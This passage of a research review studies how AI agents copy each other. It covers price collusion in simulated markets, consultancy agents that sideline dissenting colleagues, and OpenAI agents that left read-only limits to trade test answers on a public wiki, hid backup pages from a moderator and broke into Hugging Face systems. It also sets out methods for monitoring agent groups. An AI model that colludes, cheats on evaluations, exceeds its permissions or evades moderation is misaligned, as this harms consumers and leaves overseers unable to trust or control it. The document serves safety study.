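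Anthropic found similar behaviour in markets of three to eight agents with identical costs. Given a private channel, the agents explicitly agreed on minimum prices by round 3. One wrote in the first round that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When Anthropic removed all direct communication, the agents matched each other's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching alone does not establish collusion, as Anthropic calls it, because competition can also lead sellers with equal costs to the same price. The size of the markup would be better evidence, but Anthropic gives no figures for it.

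Fish and colleagues tested whether the agents' reasoning affects their prices. They returned to an earlier point in a run, replaced an agent's written plan with a sentence, and let it choose a price again. A sentence about avoiding a price war raised the price by 0.039 on average, and one about undercutting the rival lowered it by 0.038. They also erased the agent's other notes each time, but that cannot explain why the two sentences had opposite effects. Both effects are small compared with the 0.45 gap between the competitive and monopoly prices, so the plans written in a single round explain only a little of the markup.

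The agents also tended to lower their prices after a rival did, which Fish and colleagues interpret as punishment. With the instructions that produced the higher prices, an agent cut its price by about one cent after a rival cut its price by 10 cents. This is a weak punishment, and simple imitation would produce the same pattern.

### Changing what sellers see and who they face

Keppo and colleagues varied whether two copies of an open DeepSeek model could see each other's past prices. When both could, they charged 22% more than the competitive price. When one could not, the markup fell to 7%. Sellers with fixed habits would have ignored the change, so a shared prior cannot be the whole explanation. But the test does not separate strategy from imitation, since an agent that cannot see a rival's prices can neither punish a price cut nor copy it.

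Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found an even larger contrast in a market where the cheapest seller gets all the customers. Agents that set a price every round from a full record of rivals' prices could keep prices high, while agents that saw only summaries of their own profits moved towards the competitive level. The second group also assigned probabilities to a range of prices instead of choosing a single one, and updated them only every 25 or 50 rounds, so the information the agents saw may not explain the whole difference.

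Lee mixed models instead, using the cheapest current model from each of four companies with reasoning set to its minimum. The opening prices directly measure shared priors, because the agents set them before seeing anything. All 220 Gemini sellers opened at 3.00 and all 220 Claude sellers at 2.50, both well above the monopoly price of 2.05.

In four of the 20 markets with only Gemini sellers, the price stayed at 3.00. Each firm earned less than half of what it would have earned under competition, yet the agents described this as a stable cooperative equilibrium. Their shared prior determined the starting price, and they stayed there when a competent strategist would have moved away.

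Even the more profitable markets showed little sign of punishment. After round 30, Gemini sellers lowered their price in response to a new undercut only 22% of the time, and Claude sellers only 18%. With these models, high prices may result more from sellers starting high and tending not to change their prices than from any threat of punishment. More capable agents that reason at length may behave differently.

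Mixing the models had no consistent effect. The table shows profits on a scale where 0% is the competitive level and 100% is the monopoly level.

| Sellers | Average profit |
|---|---|
| Four Gemini | 72% |
| Four Claude | 79% |
| Four DeepSeek | 24% |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 92% |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 73% |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 33% |
| One of each, including GPT | 2% |

Gemini's high opening price seems to have raised profits in its markets with Claude and DeepSeek, although the effects of individual pairings are uncertain with 20 runs per market. So coordination does not require a common model, and a developer cannot rely on mixing models to prevent it. Fish and colleagues also paired agents given one of their two sets of instructions with agents given the other. Agents with the instructions that led to higher prices charged less against a lower-priced rival than against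 a copy of themselves, which is further evidence that sellers respond to each other.

### A common goal without a common practice

In the pricing experiments, each agent pursued its own profit. *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead studies agents that work towards one goal in different roles. In a simulated consultancy, managers, specialists and interns exchange emails and write a proposal for a client. The consultancy's ten tasks come from cases in which US regulators accused companies of breaking the law, such as a bank that increased its profits through discriminatory lending. In two software tasks, a project manager divides the work among coding agents, which approve each other's code. One of the software tasks is to recommend news articles that attract many views, and false stories attract the most.

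Organizations of Claude Opus 4.1 agents achieved better business results than a single agent but followed Anthropic's published principles less closely. In the consultancy tasks, their ethics score was 2.92 points lower on a scale from 1 to 7. Single agents refused more often, and refusals received a perfect ethics score, but the gap was still 2.27 points when refusals were excluded. Human raters also judged the organizations' proposals less ethical, at 0.38 compared with 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1.

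The result depends on the model. With Opus 4.5, the gap nearly disappeared in the consultancy and in a task about treating hospital patients, but stayed the same size in the news task. The two GPT models tested showed no general gap.

Little of this seems to involve agents copying each other. Shen and colleagues attribute the gap partly to the division of labour. An agent that only prepares financial projections has less reason to consider who might be harmed, and ethical limits tend to get lost when the manager leaves them out of an assignment. This would happen even if the agents never saw how the others behaved.

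The consultancy agents also stopped emailing colleagues who had raised ethical concerns or refused to take part. This removed dissent from the final proposal without changing anyone's mind. It resembles the selection in the market experiments, except that here the agents do the selecting themselves.

Code review comes closest to social transmission. In one run, an agent proposed a strategy that maximized misinformation and asked another agent to approve it. The second agent had written a more balanced algorithm but approved the proposal without mentioning the conflict. This may be conformity to a single peer, or the reviewer may not have checked for a conflict. Reviewers in the study usually ran existing tests and approved the work without comparing it with their own.

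If unethical practices spread by copying, then who can contact whom should affect the scores. Shen and colleagues varied these contacts in 90 consultancies and found little effect. A more direct test would give each agent its part of the task in isolation and have a program combine the results. If the ethics gap remained, the division of labour would be enough to explain it.

### Can a bias term absorb these cases?

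Defenders of social learning theory can reply that a shared prior isn't a rival explanation, because their models already include intrinsic bias. This works for the branch names, with one adjustment. In the formula from the opinion experiments, β multiplies the bias h as well as the size of the majority, m. The bias therefore has no effect when β = 0, and an agent that ignored others would choose each option half the time. Giving the bias its own term solves this:

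P(m) = ½[tanh(βm + b) + 1]

With no social influence (β = 0) and a prior bias of b ≈ 0.2, an agent chooses "mvp-game-loop" 60% of the time, whatever the other agents do. An experimenter can measure b by testing agents in isolation and β by altering the display. The same model then covers choices driven by the prior alone, by social influence alone, or by any mix of the two. It could similarly treat Lee's opening prices as a measured starting point for the group.

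Strategic reasoning is harder to include because an agent's response then depends on the consequences of its choice as well as on what it sees. Keppo and colleagues varied how much their sellers valued future profits, while both sellers could see all past prices. Sellers told to consider only the current round charged the competitive price, and those told to value next round's profit at 95% of the current round's charged 22% more. A forecaster could measure b and β for each instruction, but the copying model would not predict how those values change between instructions, whereas game theory correctly predicts that patience raises prices.

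Copying models also describe a practice that gains adopters over time, so a forecaster can track the share of agents that have adopted it and perhaps watch for a tipping point. But sellers that agree on a minimum price in a private channel can all adopt it in the next round, even if none of them has used it before.

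## What records of agents outside the laboratory show

In the experiments described so far, researchers chose the task and decided what agents could see of each other. In May and June 2026, OpenAI's agents began swapping answers on a public website that nobody had set up for them. Nearly everything they wrote there survives, along with the time of each edit, so researchers can check whether agents at work copy each other the way they do in social learning models.

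### Answers on an old wiki

Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment with a web browser, and had to look up a number on a public statistics site. According to De Marzo and colleagues, it then waited, typically for ten to ninety minutes, and received a variation of the same question. This happened five or six times before the sandbox shut down permanently. Many runs had the same task at about the same time, but some were ahead of others, so an agent on its fourth question could post its earlier questions and answers, which helped agents still on their second.

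The agents were apparently supposed to only read the internet, but they found that they could edit DSEWiki, a German-language wiki for programmers. The site was about 25 years old and, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026), had received about 20 edits in the previous decade.

The dates in the table come from Xinhua's *Study says OpenAI-linked AI agents used wiki to communicate, collaborate* (2026), Willison's *OpenAI’s rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis* (2026), and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI and the Wiki Incident* (2026).

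| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| 11 May | Agents first try to edit a public wiki |
| 24 May | First successful edit on DSEWiki |
| 2 June | A human moderator notices the posts and starts deleting them |
| 16 June | Agents begin exchanging answers on a large scale |
| 19 June | Agents notice the deletions and start making backup pages |
| 21–22 June | Visits from OpenAI's internet addresses; the agents' edits stop |
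| 1–2 July | A last burst of edits on another topic |
| 4 September | Four independent researchers publish the record |

The agents made about 13,000 edits in the week after 16 June. The published data contain 14,591 revisions of 4,579 pages on four related wikis, most of them on DSEWiki. Other counts range from about 15,000 edits to 18,000 posts.

The researchers attributed the edits to OpenAI on circumstantial evidence. About 98.5% of the edits on DSEWiki came from Microsoft's cloud service, many usernames referred to OpenAI, and the activity stopped soon after the visits from OpenAI's addresses. OpenAI removed most of the doubt on 5 September with a statement that referred to "our agents" writing to several internet sites. Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces the statement in full.

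### What OpenAI has said and what is still unknown

In that statement, OpenAI called the episode misalignment, meaning that the agents had pursued aims their developers did not intend. It said it had considered the episode similar to cases it had already reported, and it promised a framework for disclosing such incidents. Forlini (2026) explains in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue* that the framework, which appeared later that month, is voluntary. In October, commenting on a different incident, OpenAI said it had blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation and had extended its monitoring.

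Nolan (2026) points out in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI did not say in its September statement when it had learned of the wiki. Reuters reported that officials had known for weeks. It is also unclear whether the runs were part of training or testing. De Marzo and colleagues describe them as an evaluation, but the researchers who found the posts left the question open. The number of other sites the agents used is also unknown. Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026) reports that volunteers kept finding more.

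We don't know how so many agents arrived at the same obscure wiki, and this is the most important gap for a theory of social learning. Willison suggests that training may have taught the model where to look. If runs that used the wiki scored higher, training would have made later agents more likely to go there, even if they never saw a link to it. That would be selection from outside, as in the arithmetic markets, rather than one agent learning from another.

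The agents could also have reached the same site because they shared a prior about where to look. Mowshowitz reports that people found further message boards partly by asking Sol, an OpenAI model, where it would look for one. The original researchers had asked Kimi K3, a model from another company, what kinds of website agents might be able to edit. Its list of old wikis and forums included the software that DSEWiki runs on. If models readily name the same kinds of site, agents could converge on them without having seen each other there. But knowing the software only narrows the search to wikis that use it, so the agents may still have needed training or a visible link to find DSEWiki.

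### Choosing a page

De Marzo and colleagues studied how agents on the wiki chose which page to write on, what to call themselves and how to word their messages. They concentrated on 1,201 usernames used to write on at least one page about a test question. This left out a large group of agents that only posted links, although including them hardly changed the results. Usernames don't correspond exactly to agents, because an agent could change its name during a run and some names had several users.

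The wiki had no directory, and 88% of its pages had no links leading to them. The only overview was a list of recent edits, newest first. In their first edit about a question, 403 of the 1,201 newcomers started a new page, and the rest wrote on an existing one. When agents added to an existing page for the first time, 89% of the time they chose one that appeared among the last 100 edits.

A page that received a fifth of those 100 edits also received about a fifth of the choices. Across all pages, a line fitted to the data had a slope of 0.87, close to the 1 that exact proportional copying would give.

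Recently edited pages also tend to be pages that many agents have used, so the researchers separated the effects of current visibility and past popularity. Among pages with a similar number of past authors, those with ten lines in the list were eight times as likely to attract a newcomer as those with one. Among pages with a similar number of lines, those with a few past authors were 2.3 times as likely to attract a newcomer as those with hardly any, but additional authors, up to fifty, made no further difference. Current visibility therefore mattered much more than past popularity.

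A simple model built on this result reproduces how agents clustered on pages. Each time an agent in the model moves to a page it hasn't written on before, there is a 26% chance that it creates the page, the rate observed on the wiki. Otherwise, it picks one of the last 100 edits at random and goes to that page. Each choice puts the page back at the top of the list of recent edits, where the next agent is more likely to see it. The table shows how many pages attracted at least a given number of agents.

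| Agents on the page | Share of pages, observed | Share of pages, model |
|---|---|---|
| 5 or more | 21% | 19% |
| 10 or more | 9.7% | 8.4% |
| 20 or more | 3.1% | 2.8% |
| 40 or more | 0.7% | 0.5% |

De Marzo and colleagues conclude that agents picked pages from what was visible without evaluating them. But the reflection problem arises here too, because the agents' tasks could produce the same pattern. If 20% of the agents running at some moment have a question about OECD statistics, the page on that topic will receive roughly 20% of the recent edits, and the next agent will have about a 20% chance of needing it. That agent's chance of choosing the page will match the page's share of the list of recent edits, even if the agent guesses the page's name without looking at the list.

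This explanation would also account for the weak effect of past popularity, since a page about a finished task is useless to a newcomer. A better test would compare only pages about the newcomer's own task. The 679 task pages covered 41 families of tasks, so many agents must have had several suitable pages to choose from.

### Choosing a name

The wiki asked each editor for a username, and the agents built theirs from capitalised pieces, as in "OpenAIResearchHelperMay08". The 1,201 names contain 4,128 pieces but only 256 different ones. "Open" appears in 432 names, "Agent" in 295 and "Scout" in 138.

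A shared prior could easily explain why many OpenAI agents put "OpenAI" in their names, but not why the popular names changed within days. Many newcomers used "Watcher" on 17 June, "Feb" on 18 June, and "Scout" and "OECD" on 20 June. If 20% of the last thirty names contained "Scout", about 20% of newcomers used it too. In a comparison of the last thirty names with the thirty before them, the recent names had a coefficient of 0.83 and the older ones 0.19. The names on the page where a newcomer first wrote predicted its own name better than those in the list of recent edits did, with coefficients of 0.64 and 0.37.

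A fixed prior would not make agents favour recent names, but changing tasks might. "OECD" presumably became popular when agents had to look up OECD data. "Scout" and "Watcher" are better evidence of copying, because agents would not get them from a statistics site.

De Marzo and colleagues modeled the names using proportional copying with innovation, which other researchers had applied to human first names. Each simulated agent builds a name from three pieces. For each piece, it has a 93% chance of copying from the last thirty names and otherwise invents a new one.

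The model produces 252 different pieces, and its most common piece appears 477 times, compared with 432 on the wiki. The researchers chose the 7% rate to fit these two features, so the matches are weak evidence for the model. The number of different pieces is simply 7% of 1,201 × 3. The model also reproduces the frequencies of the other pieces, which it was not fitted to match, but many processes generate such a heavy-tailed distribution. The measured response to recent names is therefore stronger evidence of copying than the model's fit.

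### Choosing words

De Marzo and colleagues analyzed 17 cases in which agents could word the same thing in two ways. They compared each agent's first such choice with the wording already on the page.

| Type of choice | Example | Slope | Average sum of the two floors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Names coined on the wiki (2 cases) | "R4" or "#4" for the fourth question | 0.94 | 0.09 |
| Near-synonyms (7 cases) | "relay" or "bridge" | 0.79 | 0.23 |
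| Typographic habits (8 cases) | "1,234" or "1234" | 0.86 | 0.28 |

A floor is the probability that an agent uses a form when the page shows only the alternative. For example, agents that saw only "#4" still wrote "R4" 5% of the time, and those that saw only "confirmed" wrote "CONFIRMED" 14% of the time. Between these extremes, the researchers describe the response with a straight line:

P = μA + (1 − μA − μB)ρ

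Here P is the probability that the agent writes form A, ρ is A's share of the examples it can see, and μA and μB are the floors for the two forms. With floors of 0.05 for "R4" and 0.04 for "#4", an agent that sees "R4" in 70% of examples writes it 69% of the time. The earlier invented example of proportional copying with occasional errors has the same mathematical form.

By this formula, the slope should equal one minus the sum of the floors. This is roughly true for the coined names and the near-synonyms, but for typographic habits the formula gives 0.72 and the pooled slope is 0.86. Pooling different cases could explain the discrepancy. If the model tends to write large numbers with commas, most pages will show commas and most newcomers will use them, which raises the pooled slope even if no agent copies another. The researchers fitted the floors separately for each case, so the floors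 are probably a better guide to how strongly agents copied.

When most examples on a page used one form but most recent uses across the wiki used the other, newcomers followed the page in 72% of 348 cases. Agents' own earlier choices also mattered. Agents that had earlier chosen a different form from the page's switched to the page's form 77% of the time for near-synonyms, but only about half the time for coined names and typographic habits. Agents on the wiki therefore responded to more than the current mix of examples, which was all that agents in the opinion experiments could respond to.

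The wiki did not settle on one style because agents mostly followed the page they were on. Conventions formed locally, as in the naming-game networks where separate clusters settled on different letters. On average, two uses on the same page were 19 percentage points more likely to match than two uses on different pages. A simulation that combined the page model with the wording rule gave a gap of 15 points. Some of the observed gap may come from agents that wrote several times on the same page and kept to their own style.

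### Who writes first

De Marzo and colleagues warn that whoever writes first can steer such a population without any access to the models or their instructions. The wording rule gives an idea of how strong this effect could be. Suppose each new agent responds to all earlier uses on a page, with the floors of 0.05 and 0.04 from the example. After 100 uses, an average of 86% will be "R4" if the first entry uses "R4", and 18% if it uses "#4". With floors of 0.14 for both forms, closer to those for typographic habits, the averages would be 65% and 35%.

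A single early entry thus has a large and lasting influence on new terms, but much less where the model already has a habit. The influence lasts because old entries stay on the page and continue to affect what agents write. If agents saw only the latest few entries, the first one would soon stop affecting them, so the moderator's deletions may have weakened conventions as well as removed answers.

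This calculation covers only arbitrary forms. An outsider who planted a false answer might have less success, because agents could check it against the statistics site. De Marzo and colleagues extend their warning to procedures and claims about the right answer, but they measured neither.

### Field slopes and laboratory slopes

The wiki and opinion-experiment measurements come from separate papers, so comparing them is an inference rather than a published result. In the laboratory formula, β measures how strongly the majority influences an agent. In a plot of that formula against the share ρ instead of the majority's lead (m = 2ρ − 1), β is also the slope at the midpoint, where both options are equally likely.

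In the opinion experiments, a majority could persist against the agents' own bias only if β was above 1. The slopes on the wiki were all below 1. A straight line with such a slope crosses the diagonal once, at a share of μA/(μA + μB), so a large, well-mixed group would have one equilibrium and no tipping point. On this evidence, the agents were not conformists but copied proportionally, with some habits of their own. A forecaster who assumed the conformity seen in the laboratory would have wrongly expected the whole wiki to settle on one style.

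The slopes alone do not quite settle whether the response is a straight line or an S-shape. A straight line fitted to an S-shaped curve with β = 1.2, using equally many observations at every share, has a slope of only about 0.95. If nearly all the observations come from pages that use a single form, even β = 1.7 would give a slope of 0.94. The deciding evidence is how agents respond to evenly mixed pages. De Marzo and colleagues report that the averages rise almost along the diagonal, which favours a straight line, but a mild S-shape could be hard to see.

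Their estimates of what agents saw could also hide conformity. The wiki stored the contents of each page but not what each agent had read. If an agent read only the top of a page and followed the majority there, its choices would match the whole page less closely, and the measured slope would be too low. Shared tasks and habits would make the slope too high. Without OpenAI's logs, nobody can tell which error is larger.

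Even if the slopes are accurate, the laboratory results may still be right for their own setting. The opinion experiments used different models and asked them to choose between two listed options. The wiki agents wrote freely while working on a timed task, so their choice of "relay" or "bridge" was incidental. A model could well adopt the majority view disproportionately often when asked for its opinion, but pick up words in proportion to how often others use them.

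### What copying leaves unexplained

The page, name and wording matter only once an agent has decided to use the wiki. That decision was the unintended collective strategy, and none of the three models covers it. The simulations take the numbers of agents and of edits by each agent from the record, so they could not have predicted the jump in activity on 16 June. Activity may have jumped because OpenAI started a new batch of tests that day. The earliest posts on DSEWiki were lists of links, and agents began exchanging answers more than three weeks later.

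To find out whether the practice of posting answers spread by social learning, researchers would need to know how many agents saw the posted answers and ignored them. Those agents left no trace on the wiki, nor did agents that read the answers without posting any. OpenAI could measure how seeing others' posts changed an agent's chance of posting its own by comparing runs in which the agent opened the wiki with similar runs in which it did not.

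The agents' motives are also unclear. Reading the answers helps an agent that is short of time, but posting them helps only agents that are further behind. Discussing a later incident with OpenAI's agents, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio argues that training had probably rewarded cheating whenever the scoring program failed to detect it (quoted in Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*). Similar training could explain why the wiki agents looked for answers, but not why they posted them. An agent might post because it expects copies of itself to do the same, or because training has given it a habit of helping other agents. The agents' written reasoning might show which, but OpenAI has not published it for these runs.

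None of the three models includes payoffs either. An agent gains almost nothing by writing "R4" instead of "#4", so the measurements could not have shown payoff-biased imitation even if the agents practised it. Answers and workarounds differ much more in value. The danger such a medium could pose depends partly on whether useful ones spread faster than useless ones, which is still unknown. Shared methods will improve over time if agents favour what works, whereas agents that copy whatever is visible will spread bad methods as easily as good ones.

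The record may contain enough to show whether agents copied selectively. The statistics are public, so researchers could check which posted answers were wrong. Later agents that repeated a correct answer may have looked it up themselves, but those that repeated an unusual mistake probably copied it. Researchers could then compare how often later agents repeated mistakes with how often they corrected them.

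Copying can also explain only part of how the backup pages arose. When agents noticed that the moderator was deleting pages in alphabetical order, they created copies with names beginning with "ZZZ", which would come last. Others could then imitate the prefix, but the first agent to use it had to work out what the moderator was doing. A model in which innovation is random doesn't explain why such an idea would appear just when the agents need it.

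De Marzo and colleagues also built their models after the episode had ended. Because every edit has a date, researchers could run a stricter test by estimating the copying rates from the first three days of heavy activity, 16 to 18 June, and using them to forecast the names and wording of the next four days. A good forecast would support the models much more strongly than a fit to the complete record, though it would still take the number of agents as given.

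### A network built for agents

Most other observations of agents outside the laboratory come from sites designed for them. In February 2026, De Marzo and Garcia published an analysis of Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents post, comment and vote. They found heavy-tailed patterns of activity and popularity similar to those on human forums. These patterns are again weak evidence for any particular copying rule.

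Moltbook is also harder to interpret than the wiki because each agent has a human owner, who can give it a personality, suggest topics or tell it what to post. If many agents take up the same idea, they may have copied each other, or their owners may have read the same news. One person running many accounts could also start a wave of similar posts. The agents are also there to interact, so their conversations show little about whether agents with a different task would seek each other out.

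### Peers as a reason

The wiki data contain what agents wrote but not their reasoning. OpenAI has released a few excerpts of agents' reasoning from other incidents. In July 2026, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and one of them gave "peers doing it" as a reason to continue. Anderson questions how strong this influence was, because agents probably found the others' messages only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, and may have used their peers' example mainly to justify what they were doing anyway.

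Forlini describes a separate case in which agents used an internal software repository to exchange progress reports and requests for help. One agent read that others considered their task impossible and wrote, "That's significant evidence." It concluded that its own answer would probably be incomplete too.

This kind of inference leads to information cascades. Several agents failing separately is some evidence that a task is impossible, but if they have read each other's notes, their agreement may rest on a single failed attempt. Proportional copying doesn't require such reasoning, so agents may use one copying rule to pick a word and another to judge whether to give up. One published quotation cannot show how often agents reason this way.

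## What monitoring could detect and how early

Developers can measure quantities in the copying models, such as how strongly agents follow a majority and which option they favor on their own. They can measure some of these before deployment. Others require a running group of agents, and those measurements help only if they reveal a change early enough for developers to act.

### Tests before deployment

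The most direct test is to measure the response curve using the agent's real task, instructions and tools. The shared notes contain work by invented predecessors, some of whom took a particular shortcut.

The weaker an agent's conformity, the more runs are needed to distinguish it from proportional copying. If 70% of the examples show the shortcut, a fairly strong conformist (β = 2) takes it 83% of the time, and a hundred runs would usually be enough to tell it from a proportional copier. A weak conformist (β = 1.2) takes the shortcut 72% of the time, and telling it from a proportional copier would require roughly 3,000 runs. This small difference matters because a group can have a tipping point only if β is above 1. If each run takes an hour of an agent's work, many developers will be unable to do enough runs to detect weak conformity.

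The test also has to use the exact prompt. Bin Tareaf found that one open model cooperated 58 percentage points less when the prompt listed the same two actions in reverse order. Only 8 of 71 comparisons showed a clear effect from changing the presentation, but a developer cannot know in advance which changes will matter.

The developer can then simulate the group at its intended size and run agents in isolation to see what they do. But these tests cover only behaviour that someone thought to look for.

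*Colosseum* describes a more open-ended test, in which two agents in a cooperative group get a private channel and no suggestion of how to use it. The groups schedule meetings, assign software tickets or transfer hospital patients. Every outcome has a known score, so the auditors can calculate each agent's regret, which is how much more it could have scored if it alone had chosen differently. The pair has an advantage if its average regret is lower than the other agents'. A language model separately rates the messages for signs of collusion on a scale from 0 to 5.

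With the private channel, the pair's advantage rose for 11 of 19 models, but the rating of the messages rose by a point or more for only two. When the auditors told the pair to maximize its own joint reward, each measure rose for 15 models. An auditor who read only the messages could miss pairs that gained from the channel. But the evidence for collusion without instructions is weak, because chance alone would raise the advantage for about half of the models. The method also requires a known objective, and the auditors have to know which agents form the pair.

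### Measures for a running group

Once agents are running, a developer can track how behaviour spreads through the group.

| Measure | How to calculate it | Data needed |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity of strategies | One divided by the sum of the squared shares of all strategies | The strategy each agent used |
| Traceable share | How much more often agents use a method if they saw it on a shared page | A log of what each agent read |
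| Concentration of lineages | The chance that two current prompts or files descend from the same original | A record of what each was copied from |
| Recovery speed | The time the mix of strategies takes to return after a disturbance | Frequent measurements of the mix |

The diversity measure gives an effective number of strategies. If three strategies have shares of 40%, 30% and 30%, the effective number is 2.9. If one grows to 90% and the others shrink to 5% each, it falls to 1.2. Such a fall suggests a strategy is spreading, whereas a low value from the start suggests a shared prior. The developer should also calculate the measure within clusters, because separate clusters can settle on different conventions.

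It is difficult to tell whether agents learned a behaviour from a page. De Marzo and colleagues report that 94% of the pieces in agents' usernames on the wiki had appeared in an earlier name, but agents with a shared prior could have produced many of these without copying. Comparing agents that opened a page with agents that did not is more informative. If 40% of the agents that opened a page use its workaround, compared with 10% of the others, the page may have raised use of the workaround by up to 30 percentage points. That figure could be too high, because agents that open such a page may already be looking for a workaround. Hiding the page from a random half of the agents would remove this problem.

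Concentrated lineages show that many agents depend on one source, but not whether that source is bad. They appeared both in the token market, where accuracy collapsed, and in groups that copied each other's skill files, where agents were about as accurate as solo learners.

### How recovery slows near a tipping point

The theory's most specific prediction is about recovery speed. Suppose 50 agents can follow an approved procedure, B, or take a shortcut, A. Each leans slightly towards the shortcut but usually follows the procedure because most of the others do. In the majority-following model from *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, let β = 2 and h = 0.1. The group then rests at m ≈ −0.93, with about 97% of agents following the procedure.

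If each agent chooses once per round on average, m changes at the rate

dm/dt = tanh[β(m + h)] − m

At the resting point this is zero. Now suppose that a disturbance, such as a few agents trying the shortcut, moves the group a small distance d away. The slope of tanh is one minus the square of its value, and its value at the resting point is m. The first term therefore changes by β(1 − m²)·d, while the second changes by d. The disturbance shrinks at the rate

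recovery rate = 1 − β(1 − m²)

The subtracted part is the share of the disturbance that agents recreate by copying each other. At m = −0.93 the recovery rate is 0.73 per round, so the disturbance falls to about 37% of its original size in 1/0.73 ≈ 1.4 rounds.

If the shortcut becomes more tempting, perhaps because deadlines get tighter, h rises and the group moves towards its tipping point. The table shows what happens on the way, and its last column gives how many more agents would have to take the shortcut to tip the group.

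| Bias towards the shortcut (h) | Agents following the procedure | Recovery rate | Recovery time (rounds) | Agents needed to tip the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 97% | 0.73 | 1.4 | 18 |
| 0.20 | 94% | 0.53 | 1.9 | 11 |
| 0.25 | 90% | 0.29 | 3.5 | 5 |
| 0.264 | 88% | 0.125 | 8 | 2 |

The majority following the procedure becomes unstable at h ≈ 0.27, where m ≈ −0.71 and about 85% of agents still follow it. Most of the slowing in recovery from disturbances occurs just before that point. At h = 0.20, three quarters of the way to the critical value, a disturbance lasts only half a round longer than at h = 0.10.

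A group of 50 would probably tip before recovery slowed to eight rounds. At h = 0.25, the number of agents taking the shortcut typically varies by about four from chance alone, and five more would tip the group. Random variation is proportionally smaller in larger groups, so the slowing should be easier to see there.

The warning time also depends on how long a round takes. If agents consult a shared page every ten minutes, even eight rounds last only 80 minutes.

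### Critical slowing down and its critics

Ecologists call this effect critical slowing down. In a 2009 review, Marten Scheffer and colleagues proposed using it to anticipate abrupt changes in many kinds of system. *Mathematical Modeling of Common-Pool Resources* (2026) illustrates the effect with a ball in a well. As the tipping point approaches, the well becomes flatter and the ball takes longer to roll back after a push.

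Random disturbances also last longer, so nobody has to disturb the system deliberately. As these disturbances accumulate, the measurements vary more and each one becomes more like the previous one. In the worked example, the correlation between m in one round and m in the next (its autocorrelation) would rise from about 0.48 to 0.88. An observer could look for such changes without knowing β or h.

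In *Critical slowing down in hive temperature does not provide actionable early warnings*, Proverbio, Weinans and colleagues (2026) explain why such warnings may fail. Theory does not predict critical slowing down before a sudden shock or a shift caused by chance, and its signs may be missing when conditions change quickly. Similar trends can also appear in systems that never tip.

Proverbio and colleagues tested the signals on ten honeybee colonies, five of which had parasites and eventually collapsed. They scored each indicator by the chance that it ranks a collapsing colony above a surviving one, so random guessing would score 0.5. On daily hive temperatures, variance scored 0.32 and autocorrelation 0.48. On readings taken every 20 minutes, variance scored 0.53 and autocorrelation 0.38. The average temperature scored slightly higher, at 0.57 and 0.66 respectively. Ten colonies allow only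 rough estimates, but simulations also gave no lasting signal in one-year records. With much longer records, a significant signal took about 1,600 days to appear.

Logs can record agents' choices directly, which gives a developer better data than a beekeeper who relies on a proxy such as temperature. The developer can also change a few entries in a test copy of the deployment and measure how long it takes to recover. But simple averages may work about as well, because in the worked example the share of agents following the procedure falls steadily as the tipping point approaches.

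Slow recovery can also be a false alarm when agents copy proportionally. In a large, well-mixed group that followed the wiki's rule for "R4" and "#4", the recovery rate would be the sum of the two floors, 0.09 per round. A disturbance would take about 11 rounds to fade, even though the group has no tipping point.

Another approach is to estimate how far a group is from its tipping point. *Human Values Matter* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did this for simulated communities that started with 25 GPT-4o agents, which had to obtain resources to survive. The researchers calculated how the population changed on average at each size, then used this to find a stable size and a smaller size below which communities tended to collapse. The two sizes were 19.0 agents apart under the basic instructions, but 5.4 apart when prompts steered the agents away from benevolence. Such an estimate requires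 many runs, including some that collapse, so it suits test groups better than a first deployment.

### Riedl's test for group structure

Agents can also coordinate by doing different things, in which case diversity may not fall. *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Riedl, 2025) proposes testing such cases for synergy, meaning information that several agents provide together but none provides alone. Suppose two agents each pick 0 or 1 at random, and an alarm sounds only if they differ. Knowing both picks tells you whether the alarm will sound, but knowing only one doesn't help you predict it.

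One version of the test calculates

S = I(V_t; V_{t+1}) − Σ_k I(X_{k,t}; V_{t+1})

Here I is mutual information, which measures in bits how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. V is a measure of the whole group, and X_k is the behaviour of agent k. S is positive if the group's present state gives more information about its next state than the sum of the information each member gives separately.

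Riedl applied the test to a guessing game in which ten GPT-4.1 agents each propose a number and the total has to match a hidden target. The agents learn only whether the total was too high or too low, not what the others guessed or how many agents are in the group. If they all lower their guesses after "too high", the total may end up too low, so they need to react differently from one another. In the test, V is the error in the total and X_k is the difference between agent k's guess and an equal share of the target.

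Riedl ran 200 groups in each of three conditions. In the first, agents received only the rules. In the second, each agent also received a personality and background. The third added an instruction to think about what other agents might do. To see what would happen without structure across agents, Riedl shuffled the agents' identities in the data or shifted their guesses in time.

The evidence for synergy was very strong in all three conditions when pooled over many groups. But only about 3.5% of individual groups showed a significant result at the 5% level, which is no more than would be expected by chance. A developer monitoring a single deployment would therefore learn almost nothing from this version of the test.

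Groups could also show synergy without coordinating usefully. Those given only the rules scored above zero on synergy, although Riedl found little alignment among their agents. Stable alignment appeared only when agents were told to think about others, and even then the success rate was not significantly higher. Groups did better when they combined synergy with redundancy, which is information duplicated across several agents.

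The formula is poorly suited to detecting copying. Suppose ten agents always act alike, and any one agent's behaviour fully predicts the group's next state, which carries one bit of information. Then S = 1 − 10 = −9, even though the agents are perfectly coordinated. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (Riedl and Rosas, 2026) notes more generally that cloned or synchronized parts can provide only redundant information. The formula is therefore better suited to finding a division of labour than a practice that every agent has copied.

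The result also depends on what the analyst counts as a part, which outcome the parts are used to predict, and how far ahead. Riedl and Rosas add that a full breakdown of the information becomes intractable with six or more agents, so analysts have to use summaries or small subsets.

### What collusion detectors respond to

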